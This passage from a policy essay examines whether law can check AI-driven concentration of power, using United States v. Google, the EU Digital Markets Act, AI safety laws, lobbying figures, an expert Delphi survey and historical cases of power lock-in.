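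The use of AI to help people appeal decisions is still mostly a hope. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its product was as good as a human lawyer. Newer models are much better, but they can't recover lost evidence, such as a payslip from a café that closed in 2012. An agency that received a hundred thousand appeals might also use AI to reject them. Appeals would then put pressure on the agency only if someone with the power to change the formula had to read some of them.

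## Can laws and courts correct the harms in time?

A wrong welfare bill needs correcting within weeks, but a monopoly can last for decades before a court acts. The best recent test of the courts' speed is the US government's case against Google's search monopoly, which began two years before ChatGPT came out and is still going.

### Six years of United States v. Google

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. They alleged that it had paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to make its search engine the default, and that this kept rivals from getting the users and data they needed to improve. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts the case up to the remedy.

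| Date | Event | Time since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | The government sues | – |
| 12 September 2023 | The trial begins | 2 years 10 months |
| 5 August 2024 | The judge rules that Google broke the law | 3 years 9 months |
| 22 April 2025 | The hearing on remedies begins | 4 years 6 months |
| 2 September 2025 | The judge chooses the remedies | 4 years 10 months |
| 5 December 2025 | He issues the final judgment | 5 years 1 month |
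| 3 February 2026 | The judgment takes effect | 5 years 3 months |
| January 2027 | The appeals court is due to hear arguments | about 6 years 3 months |

In May 2026, Google had yet to share any data with rivals under the final judgment. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reported that a technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies counted as competitors. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that the judge, Amit Mehta, was openly worried about the delay by the end of October. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) describes the judgment as a six-year framework. If the six years run from February 2026, about an eighth of them had passed by the end of October. The appeal, set for January according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta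 Cases For January Arguments* (2026), could still change or cancel the remedies.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, that length grew more than 400-fold between the complaint and the final judgment.

Market shares moved much more slowly. Google had 80% of the American search market in 2009 and 89% in 2020, and Mehta found in 2025 that no rival had taken any of Google's share since the trial. The case was slow compared with AI models, but Google still had its monopoly when the remedy came. The delay mattered mostly to would-be rivals. One of them, the search engine Neeva, had built its product on AI and left the market because it couldn't get enough distribution.

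The lawsuit also changed Google's behaviour before the case ended. Google rewrote its contracts to fit the remedies it was proposing, and a few weeks before the 2025 hearing it waived terms that had restricted three Android partners from installing and promoting rival AI assistants. Measuring only the time to a final judgment therefore makes the law look slightly slower than it is.

### What the ruling made of generative AI

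Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, points out that when the government sued Google, there was little sign AI would matter to the case. Nobody at the 2023 trial testified that AI chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing made them the main subject.

Mehta found that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines, though they might be having some effect. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. But the AI summaries that Google puts above its results had increased its American searches by 1.5% to 2%, so AI could either weaken or strengthen Google's monopoly.

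The judge therefore extended the remedies to AI. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, and AI developers that plan to compete with its search business can qualify for some of its search data. He relied on the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, in which a court extended a remedy to products outside the original dispute because those products might loosen Microsoft's hold on the market. The ruling is good evidence for Dickinson's claim that judges can apply old law to new technology. The delay also had one benefit, since an order written in 2022 would probably have ignored chatbots. Google is contesting the AI remedies on appeal, and MacRumors quotes the company's argument that AI products "did not even exist" in the period the case covered.

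The growth of AI was also one reason the judge ordered less than the government wanted. The government had asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying to be the default search engine. Those payments brought Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Mehta refused to order the sale because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He thought the case for banning the payments was sound but feared the effects on companies that depended on them. Mozilla testified that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. He also found the payments easier to accept now that investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies that might challenge Google. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

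Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that none of those AI companies has a customer base close to Google's, and that the ruling overlooks Google's cloud business, which search revenue helped to build. Witnesses from Google and OpenAI called AI extremely competitive, and the judge agreed. But the evidence before him also included OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,300, not far below the nearly 8,000 for Google's 89% of search.

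A market can be fiercely competitive even with a dominant firm, especially when it is two years old. But if one chatbot kept such a lead for a decade, the ruling's description of a highly competitive market would look badly out of date. Mehta wrote that looking into a crystal ball was "not exactly a judge's forte", and a court can only judge the market as it exists when it rules.

The government still wants to stop Google from paying to be the default search engine, and has asked the appeals court to consider a ban (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Without one, the states argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). This is an example of the reinforcing loop in the structural-harm argument, and it's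 better documented than most because a court has already found that the revenue came partly from illegal contracts.

AI developers may also get less from the remedy than they hoped. The technical committee told Mehta in November 2026 that Google could supply them with search results but block *grounding*, which means giving a model search results on which to base its answer (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). OpenAI had once asked Google for a partnership that would allow grounding, and Google declined.

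### Rules in advance, and smaller cases

The European Union's Digital Markets Act was meant to avoid such long trials. It gives the largest platforms a list of duties, so the European Commission doesn't first have to prove that a company has abused a monopoly. Google has had to comply since March 2024. In July 2026 the Commission ordered it to share search data with rivals and open more Android features to them, according to SiliconANGLE's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals* (2026). Cybernews' *Google takes EU to court over data access* (2026) adds that the order covers AI companies such as OpenAI, and that sharing should begin by January 2027 unless Google's court challenge succeeds.

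That would be just under three years after the duty took effect, or less than half the time the American case has taken so far. Rules set in advance seem to work faster than litigation, but they still take years. Google's objection has some merit, because search records can reveal illnesses, debts and much else that people would not want another company to see. The Commission says anonymisation will protect users.

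American judges have been reluctant to break companies up. In a separate case about online advertising, a judge found in April 2025 that Google had illegally acquired and kept monopolies. In September 2026 she refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange and imposed rules of conduct instead, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). She ordered six years of monitoring and required Google to let publishers export their data. These measures may make it easier to leave Google, but Google still controls the same businesses.

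The law has done better against some narrower harms. The Justice Department sued over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and has settled with the company and several large landlords. In September 2026 it proposed a settlement with another landlord, under which Pinnacle would stop using pricing algorithms that draw on other landlords' confidential data. The problem was a specific practice that a court could ban. But the law on pricing software is still unsettled. Within a year, two federal appeals courts reached opposite results in similar cases about hotel-pricing software in Las Vegas and Atlantic City.

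Consumers have found it harder to benefit from a monopoly ruling. A group of them sued Google, arguing that its default agreements had held back better search engines. A judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better ones would otherwise have been available. That would be very hard to show, since nobody built them. If AI monopolies also keep better products from being built, their customers may have the same difficulty proving harm.

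### What the new AI laws cover

Governments have also passed laws specifically about AI, but the laws on the most capable models are mostly about safety.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Monopoly or inequality | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | No | Developers answer to a regulator |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Public safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
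| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | No | Safety plans and incident reports |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | No | Internal controls and outside auditors |

The EU law is the strongest of the four. The Commission can demand information from a developer, test its models and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the act defines broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. An ambitious regulator might use this duty against some abuses of power, but the act gives it no authority to break up a developer or share out its profits.

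Other parts of the EU act address accountability more directly by requiring records and human oversight when organisations use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and welfare. However, the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. For now, the act therefore offers less to a rejected job applicant than to a safety regulator.

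California's law shows why a safety statute will usually miss structural harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A falling labour share is not a single incident, and neither is a slow loss of bargaining power, even if it costs workers far more than $1 billion. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for the law's main targets, developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

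The White House accord has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology companies had signed it and described it as a promise to "self-police". Good auditors might catch some abuses, but a company could keep every promise in the accord and still become a monopoly.

Developers have some reason to fear that joint safety work will lead to antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September, according to Legal 500, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint cites Amodei's public call for "coordinated pacing", though his public support for the idea is weak evidence that the companies secretly agreed to it.

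Older kinds of law are doing more about monopoly. California has passed a general ban on monopolisation, which takes effect in 2027. The ban covers *monopsony*, the power of a dominant buyer over its suppliers or workers, so it could in principle apply to a platform that used its position to hold down drivers' pay. It also gives enforcers another way to bring cases if the federal government loses interest. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division left in February 2026, and Trump did not nominate a successor until July.

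None of these laws does much about inequality. Reducing it would take changes to taxes and public spending, which a government can make faster than a court can decide a monopoly case. The United States sent most households relief payments within weeks of passing a law in March 2020. But a majority of the legislature has to support such changes, which is why political spending matters.

### What AI companies spend on politics

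American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, reported more than $24 million for 2024. These sums are small for such companies, and they leave out a great deal, including state lobbying and the influence of executives who have direct access to the president.

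Campaign money has grown faster. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group that supports AI safeguards.

The industry is therefore spending money on both sides of the argument over safety, which gives some protection against a single corporate position becoming law. This is less reassuring about monopoly and inequality, because a developer that wants stricter testing may still not want to be broken up or pay higher taxes. The figures also don't show what the spending achieves. California and New York passed their laws despite opposition from much of the industry, although lobbying may have helped make both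 weaker than their first drafts.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is the largest source of forecasts of how much policy might help. It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years.

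Power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest risks at 3.49. The experts' average estimate of the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 was 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 11% with "pragmatic mitigations".

These numbers are less alarming than they sound because the threshold for catastrophe was loose. A risk qualified if it would kill more than a million people, cause a global democratic collapse or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert who expected a few AI companies to overcharge the world by that amount could reasonably have called it catastrophic, so the 18% is not the chance that a small group takes permanent control. The study acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggests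 that "authoritarian lock-in" might belong with more than 100 million deaths.

The panel was also partly self-selected. The researchers invited some experts, asked them to suggest colleagues, and let others volunteer through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 took part. Participants chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so those who rated power centralisation may have been unusually worried about it. The researchers note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

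Comparing the risks is more useful than looking at each percentage alone, since general pessimism would affect every estimate. Mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about two fifths. For competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, the reduction was more than half, from about 17% to 7%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

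This offers some support to people who doubt that ordinary policy is enough. But the survey's description of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined a transparency law and another a breakup of Google. The survey ran from September to November 2025, before most of the laws and rulings above took effect, so it doesn't measure how well they work.

The experts placed most of the responsibility for dealing with these risks on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies in early 2026 and found that almost none acknowledged power centralisation as a risk. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Directors may also have considered the risk without disclosing it, since few firms would want to announce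 that they might become too powerful.

Compulsory reporting can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. A similar rule for AI could require developers to publish their market shares, large investments in one another and dependence on particular suppliers. Political influence would be much harder to report because, unlike emissions, it has no standard unit of measurement.

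### Could power become locked in?

According to the lock-in argument, AI would remove the things that have ended concentrations of power in the past. Rulers and founders die, and their successors often want something different. Staff can refuse orders or change sides, and rivals with better technology can overtake those in power. But an AI system could in principle follow the same instructions for centuries, and copies of it would not age or defect. If it also kept its owners ahead of their rivals, a temporary lead could become permanent.

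*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most ambitious version of this case. It argues that an institution run by sufficiently advanced AI could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years. The scenario assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The United States, China and the EU can't agree even on far milder AI rules. A company that dominated one country for 30 years would fall far short of that condition, but it could still do a lot of damage.

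AT&T's history is also evidence that concentrated economic power need not be permanent. Its telephone monopoly survived a government lawsuit in 1956 with few changes. The government sued again in 1974 and broke the company up in 1984, after it had dominated American telephone service for most of a century. But the monopoly had partly re-formed by the end of 2006, when four of the seven regional companies created in the breakup again belonged to one owner.

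New technology can weaken a dominant firm even when the courts fail to, as it did with IBM. The US government sued IBM in 1969 over its dominance of computers and dropped the case 13 years later without a verdict. By then smaller machines from other makers were spreading, and within a decade IBM was in serious trouble. Critics of the structural-harm argument can reasonably expect some of today's AI companies to lose their dominance in the same way. Proponents can answer that AI companies' products may speed up their own research, an advantage IBM did not have over its rivals.

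Political power can collapse much faster. In 1989, the East German government fell within weeks of the first mass protests, despite intensive surveillance by a secret police that still had 90,000 staff. It fell partly because the Soviet Union declined to send troops and security forces in Leipzig did not fire on about 70,000 marchers. Apartheid in South Africa ended under pressure from foreign sanctions and strikes by Black workers whose labour the economy needed. These reversals depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, so they are good evidence against lock-in today but weaker evidence about a country whose police and workers are mostly machines.

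The Kim family has ruled North Korea without AI since 1948, through two successions and a famine. It has kept power by isolating the country, punishing whole families for one member's disloyalty, and relying on China's protection. Its survival suggests that a ruling group can keep power for three generations without advanced technology, but also that this has usually required far more coercive power than any AI company has.

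The time available to the law therefore depends on when AI could replace the people whose cooperation those in power still need. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable leaves room for three monopoly cases as slow as Google's, one after another, but on Amodei's timetable a case filed today might not reach a remedy in time. Some legal tools work much faster than a monopoly trial. A judge can block a merger before it takes place, and Judge Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic within a month. Both powers prevent a change, which is generally easier than undoing it.
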